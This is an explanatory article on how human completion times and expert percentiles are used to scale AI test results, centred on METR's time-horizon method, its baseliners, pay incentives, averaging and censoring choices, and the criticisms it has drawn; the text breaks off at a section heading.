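# Human completion time and expert percentiles as common scales for AI test results

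## What it means to put an AI result on a human scale

Developers of AI models, government institutes and independent research groups test models on sets of tasks and report the share that each model solves. The sets differ, so the same score can mean very different things. A human scale instead compares the result with human performance. Two such scales have become common in reports on software, cybersecurity and biology. The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The *expert percentile* is the share of tested specialists whom a model outscores on the same questions.

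A common human scale would help compare AI models that were tested on different tasks. For example, two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each write their own cybersecurity tasks and run their newest model on them. Alder's model solves 62% of Alder's tasks, and Birch's model solves 41% of Birch's. A regulator cannot tell from these two percentages which model is the more capable attacker.

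The share of tasks solved depends on the tasks as much as on the model. Suppose that a security specialist would finish most of Alder's tasks within ten minutes, while many of Birch's would take the same specialist a working day. Birch's 41% could then be the greater achievement. If Alder's tasks were the longer ones, its lead would be larger than it looks. Knowing that the two sets are equally hard on average would not help much, because Birch's 41% might consist of all the short tasks and none of the long ones, or a mix of both.

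Test makers also have reasons to choose hard tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that benchmarks often consist of problems on which current models do badly compared with people, such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered out questions that the best language models of the day could answer. A low score on such a set partly reflects how the questions were chosen. As models improve, scores bunch near the top, and the makers write a harder set whose scores have no fixed relation to the old ones.

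Alder and Birch may also have tested under different conditions. A model attempts a hacking task through a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and runs it through the task step by step. It also has a *token budget*, a cap on how much text it may read and write in one attempt (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). A larger budget or a better scaffold can raise the same model's score.

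The two developers can use people as a common reference even if their tests share no tasks. Security specialists can attempt both sets of tasks, and their results do not depend on either model.

### Ordering tasks and ordering people

The people whose performance defines a human scale are its *reference group*. The two scales use them differently.

To measure a time horizon, the tester has members of the reference group attempt the tasks in a *task suite*, a fixed set of tasks on which the tester will also score the model. Each recorded attempt under test conditions is a *baseline*, and the person who makes it is a *baseliner*. The tester uses the baselines to derive a *task length* for each task, which is the time a person from the reference group needs to complete it. If a task has no baselines, the tester uses an estimate instead. The tasks can then be ordered from shortest to longest.

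The model then attempts the same tasks, and it usually succeeds less often on longer ones. The tester fits a curve to its successes and failures to predict its chance of success at each task length. The time horizon at success rate *p* is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is *p*. A 50% time horizon of two hours therefore means that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people two hours. Since the curve slopes downward, a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter on their software tasks.

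For an expert percentile, the line consists of people. Specialists answer a set of questions, the model answers the same questions, and the tester counts:

expert percentile = 100 × (specialists who score below the model) ÷ (specialists tested)

If 50 specialists take the test and 40 of them score below the model, the model is at the 80th percentile. The calculation doesn't use completion times, although a tester may well set a time limit.

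The time horizon is measured in units of time, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon. But the model isn't scored against the baseliners, whose work is used only to measure how long the tasks take people. The percentile does compare the model with people, but it gives a rank without a margin. A model that beats 40 of 50 specialists by one question each gets the same percentile as a model that doubles those 40 specialists' scores. Two models that both beat every specialist are tied at 100%, however far apart their scores are. A time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, but in practice it can't be measured once it gets close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

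A time horizon depends on the conditions under which it was measured. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's testing setup, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that resemble those in AISI's suite. A reader who didn't know the success rate might compare the 16 minutes with a horizon measured at 50%. AISI deliberately set a low token limit to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what models can do. It timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The estimate is also old by the field's standards. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic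 model, completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

The best-known expert percentile comes from virology. A 2025 paper reported that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists who took a test of practical laboratory knowledge, with each comparison limited to questions from that virologist's own specialty. The 94% applies only to the virologists who took the test, who may not be typical of the profession, and to the kind of question on the test.

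### Common misreadings

The hours in a "time horizon" are the time a human needs for a task, not the time an AI system can work unattended, though many people read the name that way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the research non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) keeps its current measurements, treats the horizon as a measure of task difficulty. AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, because they take fewer actions, look fewer things up and can often write a program in one go where a person would write and revise. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. A model that runs for two days without supervision might still have a short horizon if it keeps repeating the same steps without making progress.

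Nine months after the original paper appeared, one of its main authors, writing for METR, proposed a better interpretation: the amount of serial human labour that the system can replace with a 50% success rate. The word "serial" rules out another mistake. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out and finish within the hour. METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and treats a search for scattered facts in a ten-million-word text the same way. Its example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

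A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the model always solves half of all two-hour tasks, or that it solves every two-hour task on half its attempts. Actual results fall between these two cases. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third. Rerunning the model after a failure therefore helps only with that last group.

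A model with an eight-hour horizon also can't necessarily do a day of a regular employee's work. Regular staff have context that an outsider lacks, such as which bugs have turned up before, where things are in the code, and what the organisation cares about. METR's tasks are self-contained and require little of this context, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. The model also fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon, and some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, according to the METR note.

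A percentile here is the share of people a model outscored, which is easily confused with the share of questions it answered correctly. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly on a very hard test is at the 90th percentile if nine in ten specialists score lower, while a model that gets 95% right on an easy test can rank below most specialists. The virology result therefore means that o3 outscored 94% of the specialists it was compared with, not that it answered 94% of the questions correctly, much less that it could do 94% of a virologist's job.

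### Where the two ideas came from

The word "horizon" first had a different meaning in this discussion. In a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra defined "effective horizon length" as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. She was interested in the cost of training, because a system that must learn from slow feedback is expensive to train. Feedback on a guess at the next word comes at once, while feedback on a long project may take months. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition as part of the earliest discussion of horizons its forecasters know of, but traces their own use of the term more to a later writer, Richard Ngo. Kwa and colleagues also mention Joseph Carlsmith among those who discussed similar concepts, though his work is less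 closely related. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. Cotra drew on his estimates, and he left the question of training to her.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) introduced human working time as a scale for AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks, and Ngo thought it a mistake to treat it as a single threshold. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each. A one-second AGI answers trivia and recognises objects. A one-hour AGI does problem sets, writes short articles and gives legal opinions, and a one-month AGI writes large software applications or founds a startup. The time limit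 applies only to the humans, as Ngo confirmed in the discussion under the post. He chose experts for the comparison because most laypeople have so little experience of chess or programming that beating them is not well defined.

This definition contains both scales. "Most experts" is a percentile, the 50th, and *t* is a length of time. It also assumes that human time is a fair guide to what machines find hard. A commenter under the post doubted this, arguing that summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but that language models would soon be able to do the first, while the second would need new breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at the same time, but predicted that it would master them closer together than people would expect without his framework.

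METR published the first measurements in March 2025, in the paper by Kwa and colleagues, and narrowed Ngo's idea to make it measurable. The paper replaced "most cognitive tasks" with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also replaced the contest with experts with a pass-or-fail standard for each task, based on people's results. In a later revision of the paper, the 50% horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to about 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every seven months.

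Percentiles have long been used to score tests of people. In an influential proposal from Google DeepMind, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) used them to grade the ability of AI systems. A system is "Competent" if it performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues compare systems only with people who have the skill in question, so they would judge a system's written English against adults who are literate and fluent in English. Their placements of existing systems were approximate, and they wrote that firm ones would require a standardised set of tasks.

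Three years later, a Google DeepMind team proposed a different comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) again defines a system's standing as the percentage of people it outperforms, but now does so separately for ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. The proposed sample represents all adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a sensible choice for general faculties, but it would overstate a model's specialist knowledge. A model could outscore 99% of such a sample on questions about viruses and still know less than the average virologist.

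## Choosing the people who set the scale

Changing the reference group affects the two scales differently. If the new group works half as fast as the old one, every task length doubles, and so does a model's time horizon, even though the model hasn't changed. A percentile depends on who else took the test. A model that outscores 40 of 50 specialists is at the 80th percentile. If the tester adds 50 generalists who all score lower than the model, it moves to the 90th.

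The best-known time horizons depend on METR's baseliners, and both METR and its critics have written about them at length.

### Population and expertise

METR wanted to know how long its tasks take someone who knows the field but not the particular project. Kwa and colleagues describe the baseliners as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, with somewhat more among the software engineers, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

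Other populations would suit other questions. A company choosing between a model and a freelancer needs to know how fast freelancers work. Someone who wants to know whether AI will speed up AI research needs the times of engineers at the leading AI companies. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, expects these engineers to be faster than METR's baseliners. The average software engineer would probably be slower than the baseliners. If so, the same model would have a shorter horizon when measured against the AI companies' engineers than against average ones.

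Credentials don't show whether a person can do a particular task. METR sets no formal requirements in its advertisement for baseliners, *Contractor Software Engineers*. Applicants do a paid sample task that takes between 15 minutes and 8 hours, and METR judges them by the result. This tests general ability, but a good programmer can still be given a task outside their specialty. METR tried to match people to tasks, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the matching was imperfect and that some attempts failed because the person didn't know enough about the subject.

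The reference group also changes along METR's scale, because the original suite combines three sets of tasks. Seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Another 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take between a minute and 30 hours. External contractors did both sets. The remaining 66 tasks take less than a minute each, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. METR's own employees did these in a web app built for the purpose, because METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement. METR dropped any of these short tasks that more than one employee failed.

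The bottom of the scale therefore reflects the speed of METR's staff and the rest that of its contractors. This probably matters little for current models. Kwa points out that the long-run trend looks much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

### Recruitment

METR found most of its contractors through its employees' professional networks. They usually needed more than three years' experience or a degree from a top-100 university. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes both points from the paper that introduced HCAST. METR's advertisement also appeared on the website of Effective Altruism New Zealand, part of a movement with close links to AI safety research.

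People recruited through such channels may be more skilled than others in their profession, more used to self-contained puzzles, or more eager to help with AI safety, and nobody has measured how these differences would affect their speed. METR has a practical reason to prefer people it can trust, since it keeps most of its tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them.

### Context

The largest difference METR has measured between two groups of competent people comes from context. METR made six tasks from five recent issues (requests for a fix or a change) in one of its own code repositories, splitting one issue in two. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve them and asked outside baseliners to attempt them too. Maintainers then graded each solution as they would a colleague's pull request (a proposed change to the code). A solution scored 1 if they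 could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had small flaws but was acceptable, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

Kwa and colleagues give both times for only four of the six tasks:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
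| 9 (second part) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

METR summarises the gap as a factor of 5 to 18. The contractors were competent programmers, but they didn't know the project's tools. They had to find out, for example, that DVC is a program for managing data files.

METR also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on these issues. The models' success rates matched the maintainers' times poorly. Issue 11, which required only simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes. It should therefore have been easy for o1, whose horizon on METR's main suite is about 39 minutes, but none of the models completed it in about 30 attempts. The failures are much less surprising if the task is counted as 93 minutes long, the contractor's time. Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons correspond better to the work of a person with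 little context than to that of an experienced insider.

The match with contractor times is loose, however. On the two issues that took contractors 81 and 69 minutes, o1 averaged 0.875 and 0.85, which is better than its horizon would suggest. The models also struggled for different reasons than the contractors did. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Future models might handle that context better while contractor times stay the same, which would make those times a worse guide to what the models can do.

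The gap greatly affects what a horizon means. Suppose contractors always took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A model with a two-hour horizon measured against contractors would then have a horizon of about 7 to 24 minutes measured against maintainers (120 ÷ 18 ≈ 7; 120 ÷ 5 = 24), even though its successes and failures were the same.

The ratio probably isn't the same for tasks of every length, though. The three large ratios in the table all come from issues that took a maintainer five minutes. The extra time varies much less than the ratio, from 64 to 93 minutes, so the contractors may have spent a little over an hour learning their way around the project and then worked at close to normal speed. If so, a task that took a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 56 minutes, and the difference would hardly matter on a task of several days. Four issues are too few to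 show whether the ratio or the extra time stays roughly constant, and longer projects may well require more context than short ones.

In a small check on other tasks, unfamiliarity with the code also seems to have slowed people a lot on short tasks and little on long ones. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of problems from open-source software projects. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR gave four of the fixes rated at under 15 minutes to its own baseliners, who took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes rated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours each, in line with the estimate. However, this check compares estimates with measured times.

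The gap should be smaller on METR's self-contained main suite than on the repository issues, but some of it remains. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR therefore says its task lengths probably overestimate the time experts need in their own jobs. The baseliners' above-average skill shortens the measured times, and METR has not measured how far the two effects cancel out.

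### Tools

METR's baseliners worked on the same software platform as the models. Most could use the internet but not language models. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and discarded attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool.

RE-Bench was an exception. Its baseliners came from the same pool, but they could use AI tools, and they were told to get the best score they could in eight hours rather than reach a target score as fast as possible. METR set the pass mark for models at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues note that the human scores may be too high because the baseliners could use AI. Any help they got from it also raised the pass mark, so a model that fails a RE-Bench task may still have done better than an unaided person would have.

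Banning AI keeps the human scale fixed, so an hour of work means the same for models released years apart, but it also means timing people without tools that many of them now use every day. Allowing AI brings the baselines closer to current working practice, but they go out of date. People who repeated the tasks with newer assistants would probably finish sooner, and every model's horizon would shrink even though the models hadn't changed.

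### Pay

METR paid baseliners by the hour and added bonuses for success and speed. Its advertisement offers $100 an hour. Anyone who completes a task also gets $50 for every hour that baseliners take on average, and the fastest gets another $100 for each of those hours. Earlier baseliners got less; Witkin cites $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour.

At the advertised rates, someone who completes a task in four hours, when that is the average time baseliners take to finish it, gets $400 in wages and a $200 bonus, or $150 an hour. Someone who works on it for four hours and fails gets $100 an hour, unless everyone else fails too, in which case they all share the bonus. A baseliner who gets stuck after an hour can therefore earn more by dropping the task and starting one that looks easier.

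METR's contractors seem to have understood this. Kwa and colleagues write that the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early, so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR had designed the scheme to collect as many successful baselines as possible, because it calculated task lengths only from successful attempts. But people who would have succeeded slowly are the most likely to drop out, and without their times a task looks shorter than it is. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

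Witkin worries about the opposite, that hourly pay rewards slow work. In the example above, someone who stretches the task from four hours to six earns $800 instead of $600. But their hourly pay falls from $150 to about $133, so this makes sense only for someone with no other task to start and no better-paid work elsewhere. The incentive to give up was probably stronger than the incentive to work slowly if METR had plenty of tasks to hand out, but Witkin may be right if tasks were scarce. METR has not published an estimate of either effect.

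Pay may also have affected the time estimates for tasks that nobody completed under test conditions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that METR based its estimate for one such task mainly on the hours reported by a playtester, whom the contributor had to recruit. Both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor believes the playtester was honest but does not trust the arrangement. The contributor also notes that METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

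### How many people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of those succeeded. According to the HCAST figures Witkin quotes, 140 engineers made about four attempts each. HCAST tasks with at least one successful baseline have three or four successful baselines on average, and Witkin suspects the hard tasks have fewer. METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks and relied on its researchers' estimates.

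The more people's times on a task vary, the more attempts it takes to estimate the task's length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. A single attempt therefore gives only a rough estimate, and the average of several is better.

In practice, cost limits the number of people. Ten people who each spend 16 hours on one task at $100 an hour cost $16,000 before bonuses, and some of them will fail. A METR author, replying to the HCAST contributor, said that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselines. According to a comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, the still incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench have taken several researcher-years of work.

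More baseliners would reduce the random error in task lengths but wouldn't correct a bias that the whole pool shares. If METR's contacts are unusually fast, the measured task lengths would still be too short even with 1,400 of them.

### Witkin's criticism and METR's answers

Witkin mainly objects that METR draws conclusions about "humans" from about three people per task, all from its own network. He adds that the attempts aren't independent, since the same person often did several tasks. He also points out that METR calculates its published error bars by resampling the tasks and the models' results, while treating the human times as fixed. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about how fast AI is improving.

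METR didn't comment on the article before it was published, but it has addressed most of these points elsewhere. Kwa concedes that a different pool would have given different times, but says consistency mattered most, because if every task length is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth rate is unaffected. Kwa and colleagues calculated that models would reach a one-month horizon only about 0.6 years later if every horizon were halved, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long. Even the 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers would matter less than it seems, because it equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about 16 to 29 months at one doubling every seven months.

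This is a good answer to the objection that the sample makes the trend meaningless, provided that the error is the same for all tasks. It also justifies comparing models on METR's suite with each other. But readers can't use it to work out how long a "two-hour" task would take their own staff, or to compare METR's results with those of an organisation that timed a different group of people.

Witkin thinks the error is larger on long tasks. He expects specialists to finish those much faster than METR's generalists did but to save little time on the short ones. If so, the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks, and AI progress is slower. The evidence on context suggests the opposite, since unfamiliarity slowed people proportionally more on short tasks. If that holds generally, insiders' times would be more spread out than METR's, and horizons measured against insiders would grow faster. But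 knowing a codebase is different from being a specialist in, say, cryptography, so Witkin could still be right about specialists. METR has not timed a group of specialists on its long tasks.

METR also answers that the trend holds despite noise in the baselines. Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task length by a random factor, based on how much baseline times vary, and the projected date of a one-month horizon barely changed. They also repeated the analysis using only the best time for each task, then only the worst time, then only the baseliners whose abilities they were most sure of, and got largely the same results. These checks show that a few unusually fast or slow people don't produce the trend. The best-time check also gives some idea of what a more skilled group would do. But all the times come from METR's own pool, so the checks can't reveal a bias that its members share.

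Kwa argues that even an error that grows with task length would have little effect, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. His argument holds for the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If METR had overstated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of three relative to its shortest, the true range would be 11.7 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become about eight.

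The argument is much weaker for the recent trend, which covers a smaller range. GPT-4o has a horizon of about 9 minutes and o3 has a horizon of about 110 minutes, a difference of 3.6 doublings. If the tasks that determine o3's horizon were a third as long as METR thinks, the difference would be only 2 doublings, and progress between the two models would have been little more than half as fast as it appeared. Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. The HCAST contributor found that the trend hardly changed when tasks with estimated lengths were excluded, but suggested that this might be because the models of the time failed most of those tasks.

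Newer models do complete many of them. In its 2026 analysis, METR confirms Witkin's point that its error bars leave out the noise in task lengths, but finds that this noise made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon is about 12 hours, a correction might lower the figure by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this estimate very uncertain. METR's claim that noise doesn't matter was therefore sound for the models in the original paper but is less sound for the latest ones.

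In the comments under the article in the magazine Transformer, a reader asked Witkin to predict how a group recruited and paid differently would perform, so that someone could test the prediction. Witkin said he might, but maintained that the graph should not change anyone's view of how fast AI is improving. That goes too far, because the time people needed accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate across METR's suite. Part of that is due to the enormous range of task lengths, but times that were mostly noise could not predict success so well. The reader's test would settle more than either side's arguments have. A second group, with no connection to METR and on different pay, would do a sample of the same tasks, and researchers would then check whether the gap between the groups changes with task length.

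### What a tester should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological tests of their models, and its section on human baselines works equally well for software tests. Under the standard, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the tester recruited them, and statistics on their performance. They should also report any differences between the human and AI tests and the conditions under which people worked, including the resources they could use. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of comparison. If that comparison relies on expert judgement, the developer should describe how it obtained the judgement.

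METR meets most of these requirements. Its time-horizon paper describes the baseliners' qualifications, shows how their success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reports that people on RE-Bench had AI tools and different instructions. It also explains that METR's estimates for tasks without a successful baseline drew on informal test runs and the lengths of similar tasks. But the paper gives the number of attempts rather than the number of people, and Witkin had to consult the separate HCAST paper to learn that there were 140 engineers, most of them recruited through METR's own contacts. The requirements cover only disclosure, so a tester could meet them all with a small and unrepresentative group.

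## Turning human attempts into a length for each task

People rarely take the same time over the same task, and some never finish it. To place the task on a scale of human working time, a tester has to reduce these attempts to one number. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only.

### Averaging the successful times

The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. If two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, its length is √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 hours, slightly less than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 3 hours. The gap widens when one person is very slow. Times of 1, 2 and 20 hours have a geometric mean of 3.4 hours and an arithmetic mean of 7.7.

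Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so someone is about as likely to take three times as long as usual as to finish in a third of the usual time. Kwa and colleagues also report that the geometric mean predicts the models' success better than the arithmetic mean. Switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%, according to METR (2026).

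Which mean is better depends on what the reader wants to know. For log-normal times, the geometric mean estimates the median time among people who succeed. An employer who pays by the hour would care more about the arithmetic mean, because they pay for the slow attempts too.

### How much the times vary

In its March 2026 analysis, METR measured how far individual times stray from a task's true length, meaning the geometric mean time that a very large number of successful baseliners from the same pool would produce. METR assumed that each person's time equals the true length multiplied by a random factor. Using the tasks that several people had completed, it estimated that the logarithm of this factor has a standard deviation of 0.78.

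In a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. So 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78) ≈ 2.7 of the true length, which METR rounds to 3. Averaging *n* successful attempts divides the standard deviation by √*n*:

80% range = true length × or ÷ e^(1.28 × 0.78 ÷ √*n*)

For a task with a true length of two hours, this gives:

| Successful attempts | Factor | Measured length in 80% of cases |
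|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 44 min to 5 h 26 min |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 h 7 min to 3 h 34 min |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 h 20 min to 3 h |
| 30 | 1.2 | 1 h 40 min to 2 h 24 min |

Most of METR's timed HCAST tasks have three or four successful attempts each, which puts them near the second row. With so few successes, even the order of two tasks is uncertain. If one task truly takes 2 hours and another 3, and three people complete each, the shorter task has about a one in four chance of getting the longer measured length. Six successes per task would help, but would cost twice as much as three, and even more on hard tasks where many attempts fail.

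The same spread also explains the 25% difference between the two means. If times are log-normal and their natural logs have a standard deviation of 0.78, the arithmetic mean should exceed the geometric mean by about 22% for three attempts and 26% for four.

These ranges describe only random differences between baseliners. METR calculated the spread from successful attempts alone, so it also leaves out the people who would have been slowest.

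### Failed attempts

Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and a third gives up after 6. The third attempt is *censored*, meaning it shows only that the task would have taken that person longer than 6 hours. There are several ways to use it.

METR's rule excludes the third person, so the task length stays at 2.8 hours. That is reasonable if the person failed for a reason unrelated to the task's length, such as getting bored, having to leave, or lacking a specialist skill that people attempting the task were supposed to have.

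A tester could instead count the third person as finishing after 6 hours. The geometric mean of 2, 4 and 6 hours is 3.6 hours. But this person still had work left to do, so if they would have succeeded eventually, the true geometric mean is higher than 3.6 hours.

Another rule divides the average time of the successful attempts by the success rate. Two of the three people succeeded, so the length becomes 2.8 ÷ ⅔ ≈ 4.2 hours. If each attempt takes 2.8 hours and works two times out of three, an employer needs 1.5 attempts on average to get the task done. The rule therefore assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, which is clearly wrong in this example, and that failure is due to chance, so a new attempt by anyone would be just as likely to succeed.

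Survival analysis is the standard statistical method for this kind of data. Medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Here it estimates the task length that best fits two finishing times of 2 and 4 hours and a third somewhere beyond 6. With METR's spread of 0.78, the estimate is about 4.3 hours. The method assumes that the third person would have finished eventually, and that people don't give up because they are unusually far from a solution. The second assumption is doubtful because people tend to quit when they are stuck, and if the third person did so, even 4.3 hours is too short.

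The rules thus give lengths from 2.8 to 4.3 hours for the same three attempts, a difference of about 50%. METR's choice of rule matters in practice because only about half of the attempts at its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so dividing by the success rate would nearly double a task's length.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the failures. They would have needed many more attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task grows with time. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to models, which seemed to be a substantial fraction of the human failures. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities, perhaps because of METR's pay scheme.

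However, some failures have causes that affect models too. If a task requires a lucky guess, for example, only the people who guessed right have successful times, so the task looks quicker than it is for a person or model that has to find the answer. Kwa and colleagues accept that they may therefore be underestimating both the models and their rate of improvement. METR also says that survival analysis would increase the lengths, but its March 2026 analysis still does not model failed attempts.

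Kwa and colleagues also estimated a horizon for the baseliners by fitting the same kind of curve to their successes and failures as they used for models. They expected around 8 hours, because they paid people for up to 8 hours per task, but got about 1.5 hours, less than the 110 minutes they report for o3. They think the pay scheme makes the human figure artificially low and not directly comparable with the models' horizons. They are probably right, since it is hard to believe that skilled professionals with a whole working day available can do only half of the tasks that take 90 minutes. The result also shows that the failures contain a lot of information, which is hard to interpret when people were free to give up.

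### Reading time on short tasks

The time for a successful attempt also includes reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which can take up most of a 5- to 15-minute task. Kwa and colleagues warn that this fixed overhead makes the lengths of short tasks hard to interpret.

Suppose every task takes 4 minutes to read. Two tasks with 2 and 8 minutes of work then have lengths of 6 and 12 minutes, so the second looks only twice as long as the first, although it involves four times as much work. For tasks with 2 and 8 hours of work, the same 4 minutes barely change the ratio. Fixed reading time therefore inflates the lengths of short tasks and reduces the ratios between them.

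METR timed its tasks of under a minute differently. Three or four employees attempted each one, and the timer started after they had read the general instructions, so it covered only reading the question and choosing an answer. Times for the other tasks include reading the general instructions, so a one-minute task may involve less work than its position on METR's scale suggests.

### Estimates by researchers and task creators

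Timing people is expensive, and very hard tasks may have no successful attempts to time. In these cases METR relies on expert estimates or on completion times from quality-assurance tests, in which people try a task to check that it works. *HCAST*'s published lengths use the task creator's forecast when nobody has completed the task, according to *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the time horizons of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

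To check the estimates, METR compared them with successful baselines on tasks that had both. The estimates came first, so the baseline times couldn't have influenced them. The spread was 1.05, compared with 0.78 for a single timed attempt, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of 4 of the true length. For a task that truly takes two hours, that range runs from about half an hour to nearly eight hours. One successful timed attempt is therefore more informative than an estimate.

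The estimates METR relies on could be less accurate than this. METR could check estimates only for tasks that someone had completed, and many of the rest are for tasks that everyone failed or nobody tried. METR's calculation also assumes that the estimates are correct on average, but a task's creator already knows the solution and may underestimate how long someone else would take to find it.

Researchers who reuse METR's task lengths don't always allow for this much error. *Think Fast* uses the lengths of METR's public HCAST tasks. METR publishes no upper and lower limits for these, so *Think Fast* sets its own at 0.7 and 1.5 times each length. Limits that narrow would suit a task with six to eight successful attempts. METR's measured spread gives an 80% range of about 0.6 to 1.8 times the true length for three attempts, and about 0.3 to 4 times for an estimate.

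Noise also biases the estimated lengths of the longest tasks upward. A suite contains few tasks that truly take 30 hours and many more that take 8 or 10. If some of the shorter ones are estimated at three times their true length, they end up among the 30-hour tasks and may outnumber the genuine ones. METR therefore thinks it has probably overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks, which could inflate the horizons of the most capable models.

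Kwa and colleagues expected the opposite, that ignoring failures makes long tasks look too short. Both effects can occur at once. Leaving out failures makes the tasks that METR timed look shorter, while selecting extreme values affects both timed and estimated tasks, especially estimated ones because estimates are noisier. Since most of METR's longer tasks have no baselines, overestimation may well be the larger problem at the top of the scale, but METR has not measured the two effects together. Timing more people on the longest tasks would help only if the testers also recorded who gave up and why.

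Most task lengths in AISI's cyber suite are also expert estimates, but METR's factor of 4 may not apply to them because AISI's experts could be better or worse at estimating how long such tasks take.

### Annotations on SWE-bench Verified

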